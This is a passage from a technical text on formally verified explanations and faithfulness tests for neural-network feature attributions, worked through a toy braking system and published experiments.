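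The third experiment used a network that takes 27 × 54 pixel greyscale pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft's right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Its average error was 0.82 metres. With ε at 5 percent, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and a more distant line. Some also included an area at the bottom of the picture, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the network detecting whether the centreline is present. They report running times for this task but no set sizes. With ε at 3 percent, an explanation took 115 seconds for a fully connected network with 20 ReLU units and 8,815 seconds for a convolutional network with the same number.

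For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran Anchors, a method that uses sampling to look for patches that are almost sufficient. They pasted each patch onto 1,000 other pictures, and the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations. They list VeriX at 100 percent in the same table, but that figure is for changes of up to ε, and VeriX gives no guarantee for the far larger change of pasting a patch onto another picture.

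### The effect of feature order

The sensitivity order made the digit explanations much smaller than random orders did, but it can also work badly. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders on a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units and ε at 10 percent. VeriX's sensitivity order gave sets averaging 852 of the 1,024 pixels, while their own order averaged 287 on the same images. Their order uses a verifier to calculate, for each pixel, how close the prediction could come to changing if only that pixel varied. It first frees the pixels that leave the prediction furthest from changing.

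Both results are correct, since each set is sufficient. But a reader who saw only the first would think the network needed most of the picture. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and that is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

Their own method, FAME, avoids a fixed order by testing many features together. Testing each feature separately is not enough. In the toy system with ε = 0.6, either sensor can vary alone without changing the prediction, but both cannot vary together. For each other class, FAME therefore uses a linear upper limit on that class's score minus the predicted class's score. If "do not brake" has a constant score of 3, the difference is 3 − f, which is at most 5 − 3·x1 − x2 in this range. The limit is −2 at (2, 1). Freeing x1 can raise it by 1.8, and freeing x2 by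 0.6. Either increase alone leaves the limit below zero, but both together bring it to 0.4, so FAME can free one sensor but not both.

With many features, FAME searches for the largest group whose total stays at or below zero for every other class. The limits take little computation but are not exact, so the resulting sets, though sufficient, may be larger than necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues used FAME to produce the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet (a deep network with connections that skip layers) classifying small colour photographs.

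### Scoring pixels with verified bounds

Verified limits can also produce a feature attribution. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Lie to Me!*, developed EVA, which scores a group of pixels in three steps:

1. Let every pixel vary by up to ε. Compute an upper limit on the score of each other class and a lower limit on the score of the predicted class. The largest upper limit minus the lower limit is the adversarial overlap. If it is zero or less, no change within the range can produce a different prediction.
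2. Hold the group of pixels fixed and compute the overlap again.
3. Subtract the second overlap from the first. The result is the group's score.

For the toy system with ε = 0.6 and exact limits, the overlap is 3 − 2.6 = 0.4. Fixing x1 lowers it to −1.4 and fixing x2 lowers it to −0.2, so x1 scores 1.8 and x2 scores 0.6.

Exact limits take too much computation for most networks, and looser ones can change the result. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each unit separately. It combines the lowest h1, which needs a low x2, with the lowest h2, which needs a high x2, and so gives 1.6 as the lower limit of f. The overlap is then 1.4. Fixing either sensor reduces it to −0.2, so both sensors score 1.6 and appear equally important. All the limits are correct, but an EVA score is the difference between two of them, so it can be too high or too low.

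Fel and colleagues found that tighter limits improved the explanations. On handwritten digits, they measured how quickly the class score fell as they altered the highest-ranked pixels. EVA scored 0.148 (lower is better) with interval propagation alone and 0.089 with a combination of three techniques. The best of the other methods scored 0.185. EVA explained 500 digits in 1.3 seconds. For a large classifier of photographs, they had to estimate the ranges in a late layer from random samples. That version has no guarantee, and its results are repeatable only with a fixed seed.

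### Why finding a set takes so long

VeriX runs one verifier query per feature. Deciding such a query is NP-complete for ReLU networks: a counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one or rules it out quickly in every case. Verifiers first compute bounds on the network's values over the whole input range. If the bounds don't settle the query, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be on or off and examines the two cases separately. Each split can double the number of cases.

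Finding a minimum set is even harder. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, which puts it one level above NP. The task is to decide whether fixing some set of features of a given size guarantees the same prediction under every permitted change to the others. A verifier can check this guarantee for only one set at a time, and an image of 784 pixels has 2^784 possible sets. The paper gives exact guarantees for a restricted type of network, which adds up the outputs of smaller networks that each receive a few features. It describes an efficient exact method for general networks as unlikely.

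Finding a minimal set takes only one pass, so most researchers have tried to make that pass faster. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) replace the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. This avoids York's objection to simplified copies. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that stores the search paths it has already ruled out and skips them when a later query covers part of the same range.

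FaVeX, the program that De Palma and colleagues developed, combines three improvements:

- It tests features in batches and halves a batch that fails. Once a single feature fails, it tests the rest one at a time, because large batches are then unlikely to pass.
- It starts each question from the on/off cases into which it divided the previous one.
- It looks for a counterexample near the closest miss from the previous search and changes only the newly freed features.

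The table shows the average time per image in seconds. VeriX uses the "one at a time" procedure, and its successor, VeriX+, uses "batches only". All three columns use the same verifier.

| Network and images | One at a time | Batches only | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLU units, traffic signs | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 ReLU units, traffic signs | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 230,000 ReLU units, digits | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |
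| 230,000 ReLU units, photographs | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 |

On the small networks, FaVeX was 13 and 16 times as fast as using batches alone, mostly because of the new search for counterexamples. The gain was much smaller on the largest network. For photographs, FaVeX was only 5 percent faster than testing one pixel at a time, and each average for that network covers three images.

### When the verifier runs out of time

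The definition of a minimal set assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer. De Palma and colleagues found this assumption realistic only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, users set a time limit, and VeriX puts every undecided feature into the explanation. The set is still sufficient, but it may contain many features that the verifier could have freed with more time.

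Wu and colleagues used a fast but incomplete verifier to explain a network with 106,416 ReLU units, and each image took almost two and a half hours. On their small digit network, using the same kind of verifier increased the average size of the feature set from 181 to 331 pixels.

De Palma and colleagues propose a verifier-optimal explanation, which sorts features into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Unlike VeriX, it lets the undecided features keep varying during later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the network with 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million weights, the standard procedure took four hours per digit and found no counterexamples, while the new one took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in the average set.

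Some of these 207 pixels might be free to vary in the final explanation, because it holds the undecided pixels fixed, whereas the counterexamples may change them. The proof covers the whole set of 457, so a developer could not submit the 207 alone as a sufficient set.

Time limits also make the method less deterministic. A faster computer can settle a question that times out on a slower one, and the two then return different sets for the same network, image and order. De Palma and colleagues mention that a verifier can limit the number of splits instead of the running time. A limit on splits seems clearly preferable for evidence that an assessor will recompute.

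### Resistance to one dangerous mistake

A sufficient set protects a prediction against every other class, although some mistakes are much worse than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign for which the network's closest other class was "no passing", a fairly harmless confusion. Reading the sign as a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous, but an analysis of all classes mostly describes the boundary with "no passing".

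The ViTaX method measures how firmly a prediction holds against one class that the user chooses. It ranks the pixels by the gradient of that class's score, most sensitive first. It then searches for the longest run of pixels from the top of the list that can all vary by up to ε without the chosen class's score reaching that of the original class. Each test halves the range left to search, so 784 pixels need about ten tests instead of 784.

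The resulting guarantee is the reverse of a sufficient set, because ViTaX lists pixels that may change while all the others stay fixed. In the toy system with ε = 0.6, if we rank the sensors by the gradient of f, ViTaX returns {x1}, as VeriX does. VeriX's {x1} means that the system brakes as long as x1 stays at 2, whereas ViTaX's means that it brakes even if x1 drops by 0.6, provided x2 stays at 1.

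The published comparison of ViTaX and VeriX is hard to interpret. On traffic signs, ViTaX listed 31 pixels in 47 seconds, while VeriX listed 765 in 1,536 seconds. A short ViTaX list means that the proof covers changes to only a few pixels, so a longer list would be better evidence of safety, although Wang and colleagues count the shorter one as an advantage. In another of their tests, an exact solver produced lists of 130 pixels and an approximate solver produced lists of 111, probably because the approximate solver could prove less.

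Explaining the largest network, which had 693,802 weights, took about a minute per image. The explanations for networks of this size used a solver called CP-Star. The source cited for CP-Star is a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so these results may come with a weaker guarantee than a proof. The guarantee also covers only the chosen class, so a stop sign that cannot be classified as a speed limit sign within the range might still be classified as "no passing".

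### How much a proof is worth

A proof holds only for the range of inputs it covers. In the toy system, {x2} is sufficient for ε = 0.6 but not for ε = 1, because x1 can then fall to 1 and f to 2. Defenders of these methods can reply that the range is at least explicit, whereas a heat map has no stated limits. Engineers can also base ε on a measurable quantity such as sensor noise. Wu and colleagues suggest that 5 percent covers modest changes in brightness from different weather. That may be enough for a passing cloud, but a raindrop on the lens or a new shadow can change some pixels by much more.

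Most inputs in the range will also never occur. If every pixel can change independently, nearly all the permitted pictures contain random speckle that no camera would produce. The guarantee still holds for realistic inputs, because it holds for every input in the range. But unrealistic inputs can distort the explanation, as they can with Shapley values, because one impossible counterexample is enough to add a feature to the set. VeriX stores the counterexample for each feature, so an engineer can at least judge whether it is realistic.

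The size of the sets is a more serious problem for human readers. For small photographs, De Palma and colleagues' sets contained 733 of 1,024 pixels on average, too many to explain much. This is partly due to the verifier's time limit, but a large set may also mean that small changes to a few more pixels would alter the network's prediction. An assessor can still check a set that is too large to read. Confirming that it is sufficient takes one verifier query, instead of one for every pixel. To confirm that a VeriX set is minimal, the assessor only has to run the network on the stored counterexamples.

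When several sets are valid, a developer can choose which one to report. With ε = 0.6, a developer could truthfully report either {x1} or {x2}, depending on which sensor looked better in the argument. Wu and colleagues suggest treating smaller sets as more trustworthy, but this does not help when the sets are the same size. As with baselines, agreeing on the feature order beforehand would prevent this selective reporting. It is more informative to free one feature at a time while holding all the others fixed. If the prediction can change, every sufficient set must contain that feature. Boumazouza and colleagues note that these tests can run in parallel. Over the full range from 0 to 2, x1 is indispensable. With ε = 0.6, no sensor is indispensable, so the assessor would know that {x1} was not the only possible explanation.

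## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

A verifier can prove that a feature set is sufficient, but heat maps and lists of contributions come without such a proof, so researchers test by experiment whether they are faithful. An explanation is faithful if the features it ranks highest are the ones the network relied on. Most of these tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network in advance.

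Comparing a heat map with a box a person has drawn around the object, as in the localisation test for Grad-CAM, tests only whether the explanation is plausible. A method that ignored the network and highlighted the most prominent object in every picture would still score well.

### Deleting and inserting features

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that need no human judgement:

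1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heat map.
2. For the deletion test, replace the pixels with a constant colour in that order, a few at a time. For the insertion test, start from a blurred copy of the picture and restore the pixels in the same order.
3. Run the network after each step and record the probability p of the original class.
4. Average the recorded probabilities.

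With Q as the set of fractions at which the test stops to measure, the two scores are:

deletion = (1/|Q|) · Σq p(x with the top fraction q replaced)

insertion = (1/|Q|) · Σq p(x with the bottom fraction q replaced)

A good ranking gives a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early.

In the toy braking system at (2, 1), with zero as the replacement value, deleting x1 first gives f values of 5, 0, 0, and deleting x2 first gives 5, 4, 0, so the test correctly favours putting x1 first. Gradient times input (6, 1), integrated gradients (4.67, 0.33) and Shapley values (4.5, 0.5) all put x1 first and so get identical results, as would the invented contributions (1000, 1). A test that uses only the ranking can support the claim that x1 mattered more than x2, but not a claim about how much more.

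Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Sarpong and Commey trace to work by DeYoung and colleagues on text, replace the curves with a single cut after the top k features:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top k)

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. For the toy system with k = 1, they are 5 − 0 = 5 and 5 − 4 = 1. Redundant features can make comprehensiveness misleading. If a system returned the larger of two readings and both were 2, removing either one would change nothing, so comprehensiveness at k = 1 would be 0 for any explanation, including a correct one that gave the sensors equal credit.

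The replacement value also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval patch on a plain background could make a classifier predict "balloon", so they start the insertion test from a blurred picture. Blurring did not work for deletion because a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real picture, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion, so each test partly measures how sharp or spread out the map is.

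### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity uses the attribution numbers themselves. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat an attribution φ as a prediction of how much the output will change when the input changes by I, and measure the average squared error:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

A lower score means a more faithful explanation. The tester chooses the set of changes to average over. Here φ is an amount per unit of input, so the tester has to divide each contribution by its feature's distance from the baseline. For the toy system, this gives (3, 1) for gradient times input, (2.33, 0.33) for integrated gradients and (2.25, 0.5) for Shapley values.

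Suppose the tester sets x1, x2 or both to zero, with equal weight. The score really falls by 5, 1 and 5. Gradient times input predicts 6, 1 and 7. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, and their average is 1.67. If the tester instead lowers the same readings by 0.1, the input stays in its linear region and the gradient predicts every change exactly:

| Attribution | Infidelity, readings set to 0 | Infidelity, readings lowered by 0.1 |
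|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.67 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.008 |

Gradient times input is the worst of the three in one column and the best in the other, though both calculations are correct. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. A developer who picks the changes after seeing the explanations can therefore decide which method scores best, so an assessor should ask for a set of changes that matches the safety claim, such as the normal error of a sensor.

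### Inputs the network has never seen

All of these tests share a difficulty. A photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score may drop because important evidence is gone or because the picture is unfamiliar.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example from a network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. It rated a snippet as vulnerable with a probability of 100 percent. Removing the 20 percent of words that plain gradients ranked highest lowered this to 27.67 percent, and using integrated gradients instead lowered it to 27.61 percent. Removing 20 percent of the words at random lowered it further, to 11.87 percent, so the deletion test would rank the random choice as the best explanation.

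He and colleagues call this problem random dominance. On two sets of colour photographs, random selection beat most of the ten explanation methods they tested. They also ran a detector of unfamiliar inputs on pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detector flagged 10 percent of the original test pictures, 64 percent after the pixels that an explanation ranked highest were removed, and 99.99 percent when only those pixels remained on a black background.

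The problem was milder outside image recognition but still present. Warnecke and colleagues had run a deletion test on the Android malware detector that reads raw program code, and the area under the curve seemed to separate the methods clearly, at about 0.50 for integrated gradients and LRP, 0.86 for plain gradients and 0.97 for SHAP. But He and colleagues observed random dominance on the same kind of detector. Removing random features from a malicious sample was often enough to make the network call it harmless, while removing features from a harmless sample did not make it look malicious.

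A test should therefore at least include a comparison with random deletion. This comparison is not quite fair, though, because randomly scattered grey pixels may disturb an image network more than one grey patch of the same area. Random patches with the same shape as the highlighted region would make a better comparison.

### Removing features and retraining

If grey pixels confuse the network because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on pictures that contain them. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

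1. Explain every picture in the dataset and rank its pixels.
2. Replace the top fraction of each picture's pixels with an uninformative value, in the training and the test data.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy. The further it falls, the more information the removed pixels contained.

The method worked as intended on artificial data in which the ranking put the useless features first. Accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features had been removed and only informative ones remained. Hooker and colleagues point out that redundancy can hide a correct ranking, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone.

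Retraining also introduces new clues. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traces the outline of a dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. Smooth maps also have an advantage: in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone improved the CIFAR-10 score of the paper's own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a later variant, ROAD.

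On CIFAR-10, the new networks lost no accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were gone. The original network, which is the one a safety case concerns, may still have relied on those pixels. ROAR tests new networks, so it measures how much useful information a set of pixels contains rather than how much a particular network used it. Suppose both toy sensors measured the distance to the same obstacle and the original system relied mainly on x1. If x1 were removed from all the data, training would produce a system that relies on x2 and brakes just as well. Accuracy would not fall, even though an explanation that named x1 was right about the original system.

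### Randomising the weights

A test that takes less computation checks whether an explanation depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test, in which the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and explains the same picture again. The tester can randomize all the layers at once, layer by layer in a cascade, or one layer while the rest keep their trained weights. A random network has learned nothing, so its map should differ from the trained network's. For a linear function f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so it changes whenever the weights do. In a second version, the tester trains a network on shuffled labels instead.

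*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three ways of comparing the maps, including pixel rank correlation and a structural similarity index. It names guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps barely depended on the weights. This is consistent with the Grad-CAM paper, where guided backpropagation produced near-identical maps for the cat and the dog.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed the check. The outcome of the original check therefore depends on the pictures as well as the method. For a photograph with one large object, a method may produce the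 same map for almost any network.

If an explanation method fails the check on the pictures that a safety case uses, the failure is serious, because the developer would have obtained much the same heat map from an untrained network. Passing is weak evidence that the method is faithful, because a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass easily.

### Networks with a planted answer

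Researchers can also build a network whose correct explanation they roughly know. He et al. pasted aeroplanes onto pictures of coasts and cats onto pictures of bedrooms, and trained a network to tell the two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy was 96.65 percent on the combined pictures, 90.10 percent on backgrounds alone and 58.45 percent on objects alone. They concluded that a faithful map should mainly highlight the background. On their index of similarity to such a map, integrated gradients scored 0.25, while SG-SQ-IG, which averages squared integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored 0.81.

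However, the planted answer is only roughly right. When He and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction matched the background in 64.55 percent of the pictures and the object in more than a third. The integrated gradients map in their example highlighted both the sky and the aeroplane, which may not have been a mistake for that network.

To avoid depending on one fixed answer, He and colleagues designed three tests around a trend. Two of them use a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in a network during training. They stamped a white square on 5 percent of the training pictures and labelled these as one class, so the network learned to give that class whenever the square appeared. Training on stamped pictures also reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

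- Evolving model with backdoor: save copies of the network while it learns the backdoor. For each copy, record the probability of the planted class on a stamped picture and the share of the square that lies among the map's top 10 percent of pixels. The two should rise together.
- Partial trigger: take one network with a finished backdoor and show it pictures with 10 percent of the square, then 20 percent, and so on up to the whole square. Compare the same two quantities.
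- Evolving model: save copies during ordinary training, without a backdoor. The network's error changes quickly at first and then settles down, and the set of top-ranked features should settle down with it.

The score in each test is the Pearson correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The table shows the average over all three tests for the best methods:

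| Pictures | Integrated gradients | SG-SQ-IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Occlusion slides a grey square over the picture and records how much the network's output score falls. LIME and KernelSHAP did worst on the largest photographs. SG-SQ-IG was the most consistent across tasks, but it adds random noise to the input, so it is deterministic only with a fixed seed. The complexity of the data affected the faithfulness scores more than the size of the network did.

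Single examples show how much results can differ between tests. In one example of the first test, plain gradients had a correlation of 0.979 and LIME 0.607. In an example of the partial-trigger test, plain gradients had a correlation of −0.880 because their maps covered less of the square as more of it appeared and the network became more certain. Integrated gradients had 0.948.

The trend tests seem to improve on deletion, since random selection no longer scores best, but they are fairly lenient. On CIFAR-10 the square covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, while the top 10 percent contains about 102, so a map can include the whole square even if most of its highest-ranked pixels lie elsewhere. He and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 saved copies, which gives few points for a correlation. The backdoor tests also use networks that nobody intends to deploy. A good result shows that a method can find a white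 square in a modified copy of the network, but the developer still has to argue that it would find a pedestrian in the original just as well.

### Pathway rerouting

A picture with most of its pixels missing may get the right label for a different reason than the complete picture did. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To find out whether rerouting raises scores on the insertion test, they wrote EQO, a program that adjusts a heat map to maximize its insertion score.

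On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, EQO reached insertion scores of 0.729 and 0.849 on two widely used networks. The best of eleven established methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. Yet EQO's maps were scattered fragments that made little sense to look at. That alone would only be a failure of plausibility, so Zhang and McMillan examined the inside of the networks:

1. Run the network on the complete picture. In a late layer, switch off the channel (a group of units that detect one pattern) whose loss lowers the class probability most.
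2. Keep switching off channels in this way until the probability is below half of its original value. These channels supported the original prediction.
3. Repeat the insertion test with the same channels off.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one. The ratio is called ρ.

If ρ is close to 1, the insertion score hardly depends on the channels behind the original prediction.

We can calculate ρ for the toy system by treating its two hidden units as channels. At (2, 1), switching off h1 lowers f from 5 to 1, and switching off h2 lowers it to 4, so h1 alone is the supporting unit. With both units on, inserting x1 and then x2 gives scores of 0, 4 and 5, which average 3. With h1 off, the scores are 0, 2 and 1, which average 1, so ρ is 1/3. Some of the score remains because x1 alone activates h2 more strongly than the full input does.

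For EQO, ρ was 0.793 on one network and 0.822 on the other. It was between 0.357 and 0.457 for the established methods whose values Zhang and McMillan tabulate. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5 percent of the scores intact, so damage to the network does not by itself explain the drop for the established methods.

Zhang and McMillan also ran the procedure on completely black pictures, with a particular class as the target. The optimised patterns made convolutional networks predict that class in 92.8 to 100 percent of cases.

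They then added a filter, ClipGrad, which blocks any adjustment that would push the network's internal values further from those for the complete picture. With the stricter version of the filter, ρ fell to 0.360 and 0.422, and the black pictures worked in only 0.1 percent of cases. The insertion scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590, still slightly above those of the established methods.

The ratio ρ cannot serve as a pass mark. Zhang and McMillan set no threshold for it, and they acknowledge that switching a channel off can put the network into an unnatural internal state, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs recurs inside the network. One version of their filter had an unremarkable ρ of 0.424 on one network but still produced the requested class from 95.2 percent of black pictures, so an unremarkable ρ does not rule out the fault. The main lesson for safety work is that developers who choose an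 explanation method's settings by its insertion score are doing by hand, and more mildly, what EQO does automatically.

### What attributions provably cannot tell

Better tests would not remove every limit, because some questions cannot be answered from the attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for all methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

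One sensor is enough to see how the argument works. Consider two systems that read x, which is never negative:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 4x − 6·max(0, x − 0.5)

Both systems return 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline of 0. To satisfy completeness, every such method must therefore give the sensor a contribution of 1 in both systems. But near x = 1 the systems respond in opposite directions. If the reading rises to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8.

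Suppose an assessor sees only the attribution and wants to know whether a higher reading would raise the output. A and B have the same attribution, so any rule must give the same answer for both. It is then right about one and wrong about the other, which is no better than a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since we can add up one such function per feature.

The theorem assumes that the question concerns behaviour near the input, that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of models is flexible enough for behaviour to change between the two. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet the last condition. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that trained networks usually behave like B. It also does not affect the use of complete methods to divide the difference between the output and its baseline value.

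It also does not apply to other methods. The plain gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the two systems because it is 1 for A and −2 for B. Running each system at 1.1 also distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than a more complicated attribution method.

Their proof relies on functions with many bends, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions, which have a single group of correlated features. The toy system has a similar problem. Removing x1 lowers the output by 5, removing x2 lowers it by 1 and removing both lowers it by 5. To predict every removal, the contributions of x1 and x2 would have to be 5 and 1 but also add up to 5, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* solves this by scoring groups of features. With scores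 of 4 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for the two together, all three predictions are correct.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a third result, that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to each model, identical for all equally good models, and decisive about every pair of features. The core proof is four lines long and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. Two equally accurate networks may rely on such features in opposite orders, so a shared ranking must either be wrong about one network or leave those features unranked. A safety case for one fixed set of weights can drop the requirement that the ranking be identical across models without much loss.

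### How often methods and tests disagree

Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On the source-code detector that Warnecke and colleagues examined, all six methods picked different top ten features.

Disagreement between methods would matter less if the tests agreed on which method was best, but they often do not. The table shows some of Zhang and McMillan's results for one of their networks, ResNet50, on ImageNet:

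| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 |
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

The insertion and deletion rankings are opposites. FG-VCE, which compares a picture with examples of other classes, had the highest insertion score of the eleven established methods and shared the worst deletion score. Integrated gradients came last on insertion and first on deletion. A developer could truthfully call either method the most faithful by citing only one of the two scores. Much of this is probably because each test gives better scores to either sharp or spread-out maps, and integrated gradients produces scattered points while Grad-CAM produces smooth patches.

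The trend tests also contradict deletion scores for networks that detect malicious PDF files. In Warnecke and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the six methods. In the trend tests by He and colleagues, which used the same type of network trained on the same data, integrated gradients did poorly, while plain gradients averaged 0.66.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes infidelity as a combination of separate choices: how to generate altered inputs, how to assess the explanation on each of them, and how to combine the assessments. Two tests that differ in any of these choices measure different things, so their results can conflict even when both are right.

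Explanations also disagree when a network is retrained. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of just 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks that differed only in their random seed. It treats this as a failure of the attribution methods, but part of the difference may come from the networks themselves.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to force methods towards similar attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values may therefore agree because they share assumptions, so an assessor should not count them as independent evidence.

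### What an assessor can conclude from a good score

A good deletion or insertion score shows that the highlighted features had a strong effect on the output under one kind of alteration. If the ranking also scores better than random patches of the same shape, the score is less likely to be due to the altered input being unusual. Neither result shows that the explanation assigns contributions of the right size, or that the network used the same internal features for the altered input as for the original.

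Published scores are also averages, often over thousands of pictures. A safety case may depend on the explanation of one braking decision, and a method with an excellent average score can still explain that decision wrongly. The developer should therefore run the test on the predictions that the safety case uses. Sarpong and Commey advise using several different tests and reporting where the results disagree.

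A bad result can be more informative than a good one. After Leventi-Peetz and Östreich's experiment with the cat's paws, for example, a developer could hardly keep citing that heat map as evidence that the paws supported the label "Persian cat".

A specific claim can often be tested more directly. Suppose a developer uses a heat map to argue that a network braked for a pedestrian and not for the shadow beside the pedestrian. The team could photograph the same scene under cloud, or edit the shadow out convincingly, and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying, and the test uses pictures that a camera could really produce. The heat map is still useful for suggesting which scenes to try.

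A faithful explanation can also mislead by giving credit to suppressor variables, which are features that have no statistical connection with what the network is supposed to detect. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises attribution methods and deletion tests for this. Suppose one sensor measures an obstacle plus electrical noise, a second measures only the noise, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The network relies on the second sensor, so a faithful explanation has to give it credit, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the second sensor detects obstacles.

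### How far proofs avoid these problems

If a verifier proves that a feature set is sufficient, the set needs no faithfulness score, because the proof covers every value in the range, while the sufficiency test tries only one replacement value. For example, suppose we keep only x2 = 1 in the toy system and replace x1 with a baseline of 2. The system still brakes, so {x2} passes the test. But a verifier that lets x1 vary from 0 to 2 finds that the system does not brake at (0, 1).

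The theorem about complete and linear methods does not apply either, because a sufficient set does not divide up the output. Its sufficiency is a single fact about the network that holds even when inputs are unfamiliar.

But a proof that an input is sufficient does not show how much the system relied on it. When each toy reading can change by up to 0.6, {x1} and {x2} are both sufficient, and the proofs do not show which sensor the system relied on more. A proof about outputs also does not show how the network computed them. If x1 stays at 2 and x2 varies from 0 to 2, the system always brakes. At x2 = 0, h1 and h2 each contribute 2 to the score, while at x2 = 2, h1 contributes 6 and h2 contributes nothing. This difference does not affect the claim that the system brakes, but a developer who wanted to claim that it always brakes for the same internal reason would need other evidence.

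## How explanations change when the input changes slightly

Sensor readings are never exact, so an engineer needs to know whether an explanation would stay much the same if the readings were slightly different. A deterministic method doesn't guarantee that it would. Suppose the toy braking system reads (1.01, 1.00) and, a moment later, (1.00, 1.01). The output barely changes, from 2.03 to 2.02, but the gradient changes from (3, 1) to (2, 2), so x1 goes from having three times the effect of x2 to having the same effect.

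The two inputs lie on opposite sides of x1 = x2, a border between linear regions. The output is continuous across the border, but the gradient jumps because the second unit switches off. Other methods react differently to the same change. With (0, 0) as the baseline, they give:

| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3.03, 1.00) | (2.00, 2.02) |
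| Integrated gradients | (2.03, 0.00) | (1.00, 1.02) |
| Shapley values | (1.53, 0.50) | (1.50, 0.52) |

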